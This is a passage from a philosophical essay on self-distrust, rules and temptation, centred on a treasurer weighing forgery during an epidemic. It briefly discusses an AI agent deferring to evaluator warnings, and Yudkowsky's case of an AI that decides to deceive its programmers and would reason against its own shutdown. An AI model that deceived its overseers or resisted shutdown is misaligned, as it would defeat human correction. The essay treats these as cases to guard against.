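Lasonen-Aarnio's argument therefore depends on a factual claim about human abilities. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks whether the same claim has to be true of AI agents. In the paper's opening example, an agent examines some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that such investigations are usually defective, but can't point to a particular error. Many people would design the agent to withdraw its conclusion.

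Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received such a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions come from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores +1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. In this example, the agent also has an inner signal that is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the unsound ones.

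| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, the agent does best to give way every time. With it, the agent does better to keep 140 conclusions, even though a reliable evaluator has warned against all of them. The signal is 19 times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones, and it is worth following only if it is more than nine times as common. The treasurer used the same test when she compared her hit rate with her false-alarm rate.

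So deference is the best policy only for an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad well enough to make up for its mistakes. How well it must tell them apart depends on the stakes. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost ten units instead of one, as in the treasurer's earlier example, the signal would have to be more than 90 times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. An agent that followed Agolli's signal would then score 95 − 450, or −355, and would do much better to drop every conclusion.

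The example also shows that an assessment can be accurate overall but a poor guide in the cases that matter. Suppose the agent has no access to the signal and assesses its conclusions using the result of a fallible check instead. In Agolli's figures, this assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent would keep, and 57 of those 101 are sound. Giving it a veto would reduce the score from 50 to 37. The assessment is wrong about so many of the 101 because they are the cases in which it conflicts with the signal, which is usually right.

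Its objections are still useful. Of the 39 kept conclusions that the assessment approves, 38 are sound, compared with 56 per cent of those it rejects. If a check uses up 0.2 units, it is worth checking the rejected conclusions before reporting them, but not the approved ones. A doubt can therefore be a good reason to check a belief, even when it isn't a good reason to abandon it. The treasurer could still think that the forgery would probably do good, but because of her doubts wait until someone else had checked the figures before acting.

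All of this depends on the signal, and nobody has shown that any current AI system has the required kind. Agolli cites a study in which a classifier trained on a language model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model scored 0.74. This suggests models contain information about their errors that they don't report. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and no study has measured a signal that both tracks whether the reasoning was sound and governs which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning.

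The treasurer also can't assume that she has such a signal. A feeling that this case is different isn't enough, although the few bail judges who beat the risk score do seem to have had something better.

She could check her log for a feature that distinguishes her correct judgements from her mistaken ones. Suppose all four of her correct judgements in favour of breaking a rule rested on counts that somebody could check, but only one of the nine mistaken ones did. The feature would then be nine times as common among the correct judgements. Because mistaken judgements outnumber correct ones by nine to four, she would need a ratio above 2.25 if a wrong breach did as much harm as a right one did good, and above 22.5 if it did ten times as much. A ratio of nine meets only the first requirement, so she could trust such judgements about reporting deadlines but not about forgery. Thirteen entries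 are far too few to establish the pattern, but using it wouldn't be circular, because a colleague would have compared her judgements with what actually happened.

### The regress of self-distrust

If the treasurer distrusts her judgement about forgery, why should she trust her judgement that she is unreliable, or her choice of a rule? *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* connects such worries with ancient and modern forms of scepticism, which grew out of the recognition that people are imperfect.

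Economists and philosophers who study people with limited time and brainpower face a similar regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, she could choose a method for choosing it, and before that a way to choose between methods. Each new level takes more effort than the last and soon brings less benefit, so a sensible person stops early. This explains only why she should stop somewhere, not whether the level where she stops is reliable.

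Part of the answer is that doubting the record of error gives no reason to trust the calculation. In an earlier example, allowing for typical errors reduced the treasurer's estimate of the value of forging from +23 to about −8. Suppose she now thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this correction is worthless. Weighting the two figures accordingly gives 0.7 × (−8) + 0.3 × 23, or about +1.3, which again favours forging. But this assumes that her original estimate is accurate if the correction is worthless. If she has no idea how reliable she is, she has no reason to accept +23, and would have to rely on what usually happens when people forge signatures.

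The treasurer's distrust also needn't spread to everything she thinks. Christensen describes a doctor, Freny, who uses a blood test to rule out one disease by simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. Freny then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only the complicated kind of reasoning. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease, and become less confident about the second. Similarly, counting the mistakes a colleague has marked in a log is much easier than predicting what donors will do, and the log gives the treasurer no reason to think she is bad at counting.

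But she has to judge which entries are relevant. She may find two entries if she counts only emergencies, both correct, but thirteen if she counts every time she wanted to break a rule, most of them mistaken. Someone who wants to forge a signature will tend to prefer the first count. It is safer to decide which cases belong together before one of them comes up, or to let the colleague decide.

Judgements made in calmer conditions avoid some of this bias. Christensen imagines a scientist who knows on Sunday what an experimental result would show. On Monday morning she gets that result, but learns that her coffee contained a drug that impairs reasoning. She might still rely on Sunday's judgement if she could remember it perfectly, but not if the drug also distorts memories. The treasurer can avoid relying on memory by writing her policy down in a quiet month. But calm prevents only the errors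 that come from excitement. If she wrongly believes that the clinic can legally accept medicine bought with the gift, she will probably believe it in a quiet month too. She may also fail to imagine an emergency in which the bank has closed.

A rule that many people have tested, like Mill's secondary principles, depends less on the agent's own judgement, and those people's independent mistakes should partly cancel out. But people who copied a rule from their predecessors haven't tested it, and long acceptance didn't make slavery a good institution. Such testing is more convincing when the people involved could see the rule's results, had the power to change it, and included those it harmed. The rule against forgery meets these conditions fairly well, although patients who died because someone followed it could not object.

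None of these sources is free of her judgement, because she has to decide how far to trust each one. But they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. A biased choice of cases would distort the log but not the policy she wrote in a quiet month, and a flaw in either would not affect what bankers learned about forgery a century ago. All three favour refusing until the bank has answered, so the rule would be a bad guide only if there were several unrelated mistakes.

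At some point the treasurer still has to rely on thinking she hasn't checked. Christensen suggests that people have a default entitlement to trust their own thinking, which they can lose when evidence counts against it. One reason is that nobody can rationally base beliefs on a source without already trusting some source. How much of that trust we should keep depends on how strictly we read Independence. If we must give up any belief that we lack good independent reason to trust, we end up in scepticism, since we can't check all our methods without using some of them. Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova prefer a weaker requirement, on which we must revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. The treasurer has such a reason to doubt her calculations about forgery, but not her ability to read a log.

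### Where self-distrust becomes paralysis

The weaker requirement would not help someone with evidence that *all* her reasoning was unreliable. She would have to reason about that evidence to accept it, and so rely on the ability she doubted. Some philosophers conclude that such universal doubt is impossible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves a puzzle about doubt that is very wide but not universal.

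Ordinary self-distrust can paralyse people if they treat every doubt as a reason to do nothing. Suppose Christensen's tired doctor is alone at night with a patient who will die without treatment. He was 90 per cent sure of his diagnosis, but after considering his lack of sleep he is only 60 per cent sure. If he can phone another doctor, he should. If nobody answers, and the treatment would do little harm to someone who didn't need it, he should still give it. He is less confident that it will work, but he has no reason to think that leaving the patient untreated would be better.

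Self-distrust supports refusing an act only when the agent has better grounds to trust an alternative. The treasurer who considers forgery has such an alternative, because she can keep the accounts honestly while she asks for help. But suppose she has enough medicine for only one of two districts. Her record of bad forecasts counts equally against either choice, and sending the medicine to neither district would be worse. She should gather what information she can, stop before the delay would cause more deaths than the information is likely to prevent, and then choose.

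Waiting for the bank's answer makes sense by the same standard. Once the bank, the other charities and the trustees have all refused, waiting longer will give her no better evidence. To justify still refusing to forge the signature because she might be wrong, she would need some reason to think that people who forge one in such an emergency do more harm than people who let the patients die.

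## Keeping the rule at the moment of choice

By Wednesday evening the outbreak has spread, and the bank won't answer until the morning. The treasurer has counted the patients herself and raised her estimate for the forgery to +50 lives, even after allowing for the chance that the loan comes through. She then corrects for her own errors with the same Bayesian adjustment as before, starting from an average of −10 lives for breaches of this kind. She used to assume that her errors had a standard deviation of 20 lives, but she now assumes 10 because she has counted instead of guessing. The corrected value is +2, so she still expects forging to save lives on balance.

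### Redoing the calculation

Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own view in *Ethical Injunctions*. Someone who knows that people deceive themselves, and that some acts go wrong in ways nobody foresees, could include both facts in the calculation and then rob a bank if it still looked worthwhile. He replies, in part, by asking, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" The treasurer's second calculation depends on her own estimate of how large her errors are.

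| Standard deviation she assumes for her errors | Corrected value of an estimate of +50 |
|---|---|
| 20 lives | −6.5 |
| 15 lives | −4 |
| 10 lives | +2 |
| 5 lives | +20 |

The result becomes positive once she assumes fewer than about 11 lives. Counting patients makes her estimate more accurate, but it doesn't help her predict what auditors or donors will do. She also settled on 10 during an evening when she badly wanted to forge the signature. Yudkowsky remarks that people who try to excuse themselves from their ethics always argue for less strictness. The treasurer could have raised her figure to 30 on the grounds that she had hardly slept, but this didn't occur to her.

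Yudkowsky's model for a better response is an AI whose programmers haven't finished shaping its goals. If it decides that deceiving them is right, the most likely explanation is a fault in those goals, so he would want it to shut down whenever it decides this. The shutdown would have to be automatic, because a faulty AI that calculated the value of shutting down would probably decide against it. The AI could accept this arrangement beforehand, while it could still see that a later decision to deceive would be a sign of malfunction. Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't worked out the mathematics for this.

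A person can copy only part of this. The treasurer can decide in advance that if she ever concludes she should forge a signature, she will put the letters away and telephone a trustee. But nothing forces her to follow that plan, and on Wednesday her corrected figure looks like a good reason to abandon it. Yudkowsky doesn't think the rules people grew up with are always wiser than they are, and he has doubts about absolute rules, as his view of the *Hydro* showed. He is firmer that people shouldn't wait until they are really tempted to break a rule before finding out whether they have outgrown it.

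### Imposing a rule and following it

The person who makes a rule and the person who must follow it can both be reasonable and still want different things. In *The Questions of Authority*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1992) imagines a parent who tells a child to go to bed at nine. The child wants to stay up until ten to help a friend with her homework. He takes his parent's greater experience into account and still concludes that staying up is morally better. The parent thinks the help will do less good than the child supposes, and that disobeying tonight will lead him to disobey later with less justification. If people should do what they judge best, the child should disobey and the parent should stop him. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991).

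Schauer supports the rule-maker's side by counting mistakes. Suppose that officials ought to override the law in 40 cases out of 1,000. Left to their own judgement, they would override it in 100, including only 30 of the right 40. They would make 80 mistakes, 70 by overriding the law wrongly and 10 by failing to override it when they should. If penalties were severe enough to stop all overrides, there would be only 40 mistakes. A rule-maker who thought all mistakes equally bad should therefore forbid overrides, even though this prevents 30 good ones.

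Schauer assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational for officials to obey when they judge, all things considered, that disobeying would be better. Alexander (1991) accepts this as true in *The Gap*. If so, there can always be a gap between what a good rule requires and what a person has reason to do, even after counting the benefits of having the rule and the harm a breach would do to it.

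An exception for cases where the reasons for forging outweigh all the reasons against would close the gap, but Alexander argues that a rule with this exception has almost no value as a rule, because anyone who follows it is deciding case by case. A presumption against forging only narrows the gap. For example, if the treasurer must not forge for a corrected gain of less than 10 lives, she must not forge for a corrected gain of 2, even though she still judges that forging would be better.

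In her case the rule-maker and the rule-follower are the same person. She had good reason to adopt the rule in a quiet month, and on Wednesday she seems to have good reason to break it. Later writers disagree about how serious this gap is. Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, gives reasons to think it might yet close, while Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, considers it real but manageable.

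### Reasons for not acting on an estimate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people can have reasons for not acting on other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Ann, who hears of an investment late in the evening and must decide by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down without claiming that it is a bad investment. Raz calls her tiredness an exclusionary reason, a reason for leaving her own assessment of the offer out of her decision.

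The treasurer can refuse in the same way, without showing that the forgery would do harm. She only has to show that she shouldn't act on her estimate of it tonight. Raz also proposed a test for when to accept an authority, which Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. A person should accept an authority if she would probably comply better with the reasons that really apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgement. A rule against forgery passes this test for a treasurer who would do 486*g* more good over a thousand decisions by keeping it.

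A critic may ask why she should disregard her evidence about this decision because of a fact about a thousand decisions. She should do so because, like the employee with twenty chances to lie, she cannot tell the cases in which she is right from those in which she is wrong.

Raz later distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which includes a fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see the mistake without redoing the sum, even if it is tiny. But an answer that is wrong by thousands may look plausible. If a gunman threatened to shoot the clinic's staff unless the treasurer forged the signature, she could see at once that refusing would be a mistake. In the cholera case, refusing may be a large mistake, but it isn't a clear one, because she could establish it only by the calculation she distrusts. She can therefore keep the rule firmly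 and still break it when keeping it would be a clear mistake, although fear may make a mistake seem clear when it isn't.

### Resolutions that stay closed

Another way to keep a rule is not to reopen the question. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, argues that temptation changes what people believe as well as what they want, so they need resolutions to protect their earlier reasoning from the reasoning they would do when tempted. He adds that unselfish wishes can also tempt people, such as the wish to help others or simply to get something done when they feel powerless. The treasurer's temptation fits this description.

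Holton reports a study in which dieters who planned what to do at a tempting moment ("If there are left-overs, I will freeze them immediately") lost more weight than those who merely aimed to lose it. But the benefit disappeared when dieters added "because I want to remain slim" to the plan. Holton suggests that giving the reason led them to reconsider, and they then found an excuse. He admits that there is little evidence about moral temptation. If it works similarly, a consequentialist is at a disadvantage, because she keeps her rule for a reason and knows what it is. Remembering that her calculations are usually wrong should make the treasurer trust them less, but it also led her to check whether this one was wrong.

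It can be rational to carry out a plan that one would change on reflection. *Strength of Will* (Holton, 2009), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The commander could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but more attacks are coming, so he plans to fire across the whole arc and turns to other work. Reconsidering would lead him to a better plan but take time that he needs elsewhere. The treasurer has a different reason not to reconsider, because she expects that doing so would leave her with a worse plan.

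According to Holton, it can be rational to keep a resolution without reconsidering it, even if one would have revised it after reconsidering. But someone who does reconsider, decides that revising would be rational, and still doesn't revise is irrational. This is a problem for the treasurer, who has spent the whole evening calculating. She could say that she reopened only the question of what forging would achieve, perhaps because the bank had asked for figures, and not the question of whether such an estimate should decide the matter. These are different questions, but it is hard to keep them apart for long.

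According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton treats a resolution as an intention to act combined with a second intention that protects the first, and temptation can weaken the second as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid.

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people may act on an earlier intention without further thought if their habit of doing so serves them well in the long run. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, objects that this works only if they avoid forming beliefs that their evidence supports. On Wednesday the treasurer's evidence seems to support the new belief that keeping the rule is best except in her present circumstances. If she refuses to consider it, she may resemble the shipowner who, in an example from the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, stifled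 his doubts about an unsafe ship and sent its passengers to their deaths.

The treasurer can answer part of this. Her evidence includes her record, and she also believed the circumstances were exceptional the nine times she was wrong. Unlike the shipowner, who ignored evidence against what he wanted to do, she is setting aside evidence in favour of what she wants to do. But Sherwin also points out that people who never examine their present reasons cannot check whether their habits are reliable. The treasurer therefore has to examine her reasons at some point, though not necessarily before she acts.

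According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Bratman added another condition: a person should stick to a resolution if she would later be glad she had and would regret giving in. This works for a smoker, who can be fairly sure how she will feel, but it works badly for the treasurer, whose regret will depend on luck. If she forges the signature and nobody notices, she will probably be glad, even if she took a terrible risk.

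Resolving to refuse might also create a new reason to refuse. Sun (2023) argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that resolutions create reasons much as promises do. Alexander's remarks on promises suggest a limit, since nobody can acquire a duty to murder someone, or even to steal a dime, by promising enough people to do it. Similarly, if refusing would be wrong because patients would die, the treasurer's resolution can hardly make it right.

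### Kavka's toxin

*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) quotes a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours earlier, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

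Once the money is in your account, you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and Kavka rules out gimmicks for getting around this problem. If you can foresee at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could intend to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent philosophers to disagree with this conclusion.

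Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* quotes a passage in which Gauthier says that it can be rational to commit oneself to an act and afterwards consider only acts that fit the commitment, provided one expects to do better this way than if one had made no commitment. Someone who drinks the toxin is ill for a day but a million dollars richer, so drinking meets this condition. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects this argument because a good reason to form an intention needn't be a good reason to carry it out. Holton is more sympathetic. He asks how we would bring up children in a world with many such offers, and points out that we already train them to treat a promise as settling the matter.

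The treasurer doesn't need to settle this dispute because, unlike the person holding the toxin, she doesn't know that following through will achieve nothing. If her log is a good guide, refusing does more good in about 69 per cent of the cases in which she feels sure that it doesn't, so she still has a reason to refuse when the moment comes.

Beddor concludes in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* that it is irrational to intend to do something one knows will be irrational, and uses this against people who think that, because they know something, they may plan to ignore any future evidence against it. The treasurer's plan to disregard her own future calculation looks rather similar, but she plans to ignore only one kind of evidence, because she is usually wrong when she relies on it. She will still listen to the bank, the trustees and the donor, whereas the dogmatist plans to ignore contrary evidence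 of every kind because he is sure he is right.

The two cases do become alike if she is certain. If she somehow knew that the bank would refuse, that nobody would ever discover the forgery, and that it would save forty lives, self-distrust would give her no reason to refuse to forge. She would have to rely on something like Gauthier's argument. She would probably pass his test, because the rule has prevented so many mistakes that she has done more good with it than she would have without it, even counting these deaths. But she will keep those benefits whatever she does tonight, so they are a poor reason to let forty people die.

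### One breach as a precedent

A breach can also change what the person does later. The psychiatrist George Ainslie suggested in 1975 that people strengthen their resolutions with "private side bets", an idea that *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) applies to Kavka's puzzle. Someone who treats today's choice as a test of whether she can rely on herself has much more at stake than today's result. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later built a model in which people can't fully remember their past motives, so they judge their willpower by their past actions. In this model, one lapse lowers their confidence and makes further lapses more likely.

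A right breach gains *g*, but if it led the treasurer to give up the rule and use her own judgement for the next thousand decisions, she would lose 486*g*. So even a right breach isn't worth making if the chance of this is more than about 1 in 486. Something similar can happen to institutions. Holton quotes two former US Marine generals, who wrote that whenever a country allowed torture only in the toughest cases, "the abuse spread like wildfire".

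But the treasurer can add these effects to her calculation, just as she can add the bad example that worried Moore. They may well turn her +2 into a negative figure, but a higher estimate of the benefits could outweigh them again. She can also make the precedent look smaller by describing the case more narrowly. An epidemic with the donor away, the reserves empty and the bank unreachable until morning will probably never happen again, so forging tonight seems to commit her to almost nothing, but she could say the same about the next emergency.

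Relying on precedent has dangers. If her confidence depends entirely on a perfect record, she may conclude after a single breach that she has nothing left to protect. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, fear of setting a precedent can also lead people to keep a rule so rigidly that they do worse than they would without it.

### Making forgery impossible

Ulysses asked his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Schauer thinks it reasonable for people to disable themselves in this way if they fear that they will underestimate how likely they are to make a mistake. The treasurer could have given the donor's letters to a lawyer, or arranged for a second official to confirm every release with the donor by telephone. She would then have had no decision to make on Wednesday evening, and nobody could have accused her of choosing irrationally.

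A barrier like this also blocks true exceptions, including ones anybody could recognise. It stops only the acts the treasurer thought of beforehand, so if she can't forge the signature, she may move money between accounts and alter the books instead. And if the lawyer can return the letters, she may spend the evening persuading him to do so. He then has to decide whether to keep the rule, with less information than she has.

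The trustees could instead announce that they will dismiss anyone who forges a signature, even if the forgery was for the best. Both Schauer and Alexander think people find it very hard to punish someone who did the right thing. Schauer's alternative is to punish only the breaches that turn out to be mistaken, but so severely that nobody will break the rule unless they are nearly certain they are right. Alexander replies that too many people will wrongly believe they are justified, and that it is also hard to punish honest mistakes. Neither penalty would deter the treasurer as much as a thief, because she is willing to suffer for the patients.

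Holton has "no easy answer" to what interrogators should do if torture really were the only likely way to save very many lives. He thinks interrogators who torture should be liable to prosecution even if they were right, but that the court should take this into account in sentencing. A treasurer who forged a signature could likewise report it to the trustees the next morning. If she would forge it only on condition that they never found out, she has another reason to doubt her figures.

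### What an earlier plan is worth

Hedden denies that a person's earlier decisions have any claim on her now, although talk of resolutions suggests that they do. *Time-slice rationality* argues that, for purposes of rational assessment, her earlier self relates to her present self much as another person does. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* states the view more exactly: every basic requirement of rationality concerns how things ought to be at a single time rather than across time. On this view, what it is rational for the treasurer to do on Wednesday depends on what she believes and wants then.

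On this view, the policy she wrote in a quiet month has no more authority than a stranger's advice, though such advice can still be excellent. If a calm and experienced treasurer had reviewed many cases and recommended never forging until every alternative had failed, she would have good reason to listen, and her earlier self was an adviser of this kind. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) similarly suggests that people can stay resolute by treating a change of mind as a disagreement with their past judgement. Her earlier self knew nothing about this outbreak, and her present self is tired and upset, so neither is the better judge in every respect.

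The time-slice view therefore doesn't much weaken the case for refusing. If the treasurer believes on Wednesday that her policy is more likely to be right than her figure of +2, she has a present reason to follow it. She also no longer judges that forging would be best, so Alexander's gap doesn't arise. But if her wish to help has also led her to believe that the policy is out of date, she can't appeal to the mere fact that she once adopted it.

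*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement across time, that of filling in the details of one's partial plans. The treasurer's policy is partial because it doesn't specify how many other charities she must ask before using the disaster exception. If she leaves such details until the emergency, she will be free to fill them in however she likes.

### When to revise the rule

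Holton thinks governments should make their policy on torture in peacetime and keep to it in wartime. By the same reasoning, the treasurer should revise her rule in calm conditions, with other people, using a record of cases, and never while she is tempted to break it, though all of these precautions can fail.

If the treasurer writes her rule in a quiet month, when she isn't thinking about patients, she may care too much about a good audit and too little about forty deaths, and make the rule too strict. Holton notes that all four Geneva Conventions were written in response to wars, to correct faults that those wars had revealed. The treasurer could likewise review her rule a few months after an epidemic, when the danger has passed but the clinic's doctors can still tell her what harm the refusals did.

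Other people can share her bias, or depend on those who have it. When the US government reconsidered its ban on torture during interrogations in 2002, its own Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical treatment counted as torture only if the pain was as intense as that of an injury causing death or organ failure. Holton says this had no precedent in American or international law. On his most charitable reading, the officials had convinced themselves that they faced a new kind of enemy, to whom the old rules didn't apply. The trustees may be as anxious as the treasurer to stop the next epidemic, so she would do better to include a donor, who would suffer from a wrong breach, and a doctor from the clinic, who would see the harm from a wrong refusal.

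A record of refusals can show how often lawful money arrived in time when a breach had seemed the only hope, though not what forging would have achieved. If it arrived in nine shortages out of twelve, she would have good reason to keep waiting for the bank, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent, and the bank may since have become less generous. She should also record her corrected estimates. If they are wrong as often as her original ones, she has probably been choosing corrections that suit her.

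To avoid revising the rule while she is tempted, she has to notice that she is tempted. Holton admits that just asking herself whether she is tempted may start the reconsideration she wants to avoid. He suspects that people rely on something like the warning light on a fuel gauge, an unconscious alarm that interrupts a settled policy only when a threshold is crossed. A false alarm does little harm to someone on a diet, but it could do a great deal of harm to someone considering forgery.

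A fixed delay would be easier to apply. The treasurer could decide that no change to the rule takes effect until thirty days after she proposes it. But if the rule is too strict, people may die during those thirty days. A charity that moves from one epidemic to the next may also never have a quiet month, so its treasurer would have to either revise the rule under pressure or keep one she has good reason to think is wrong.
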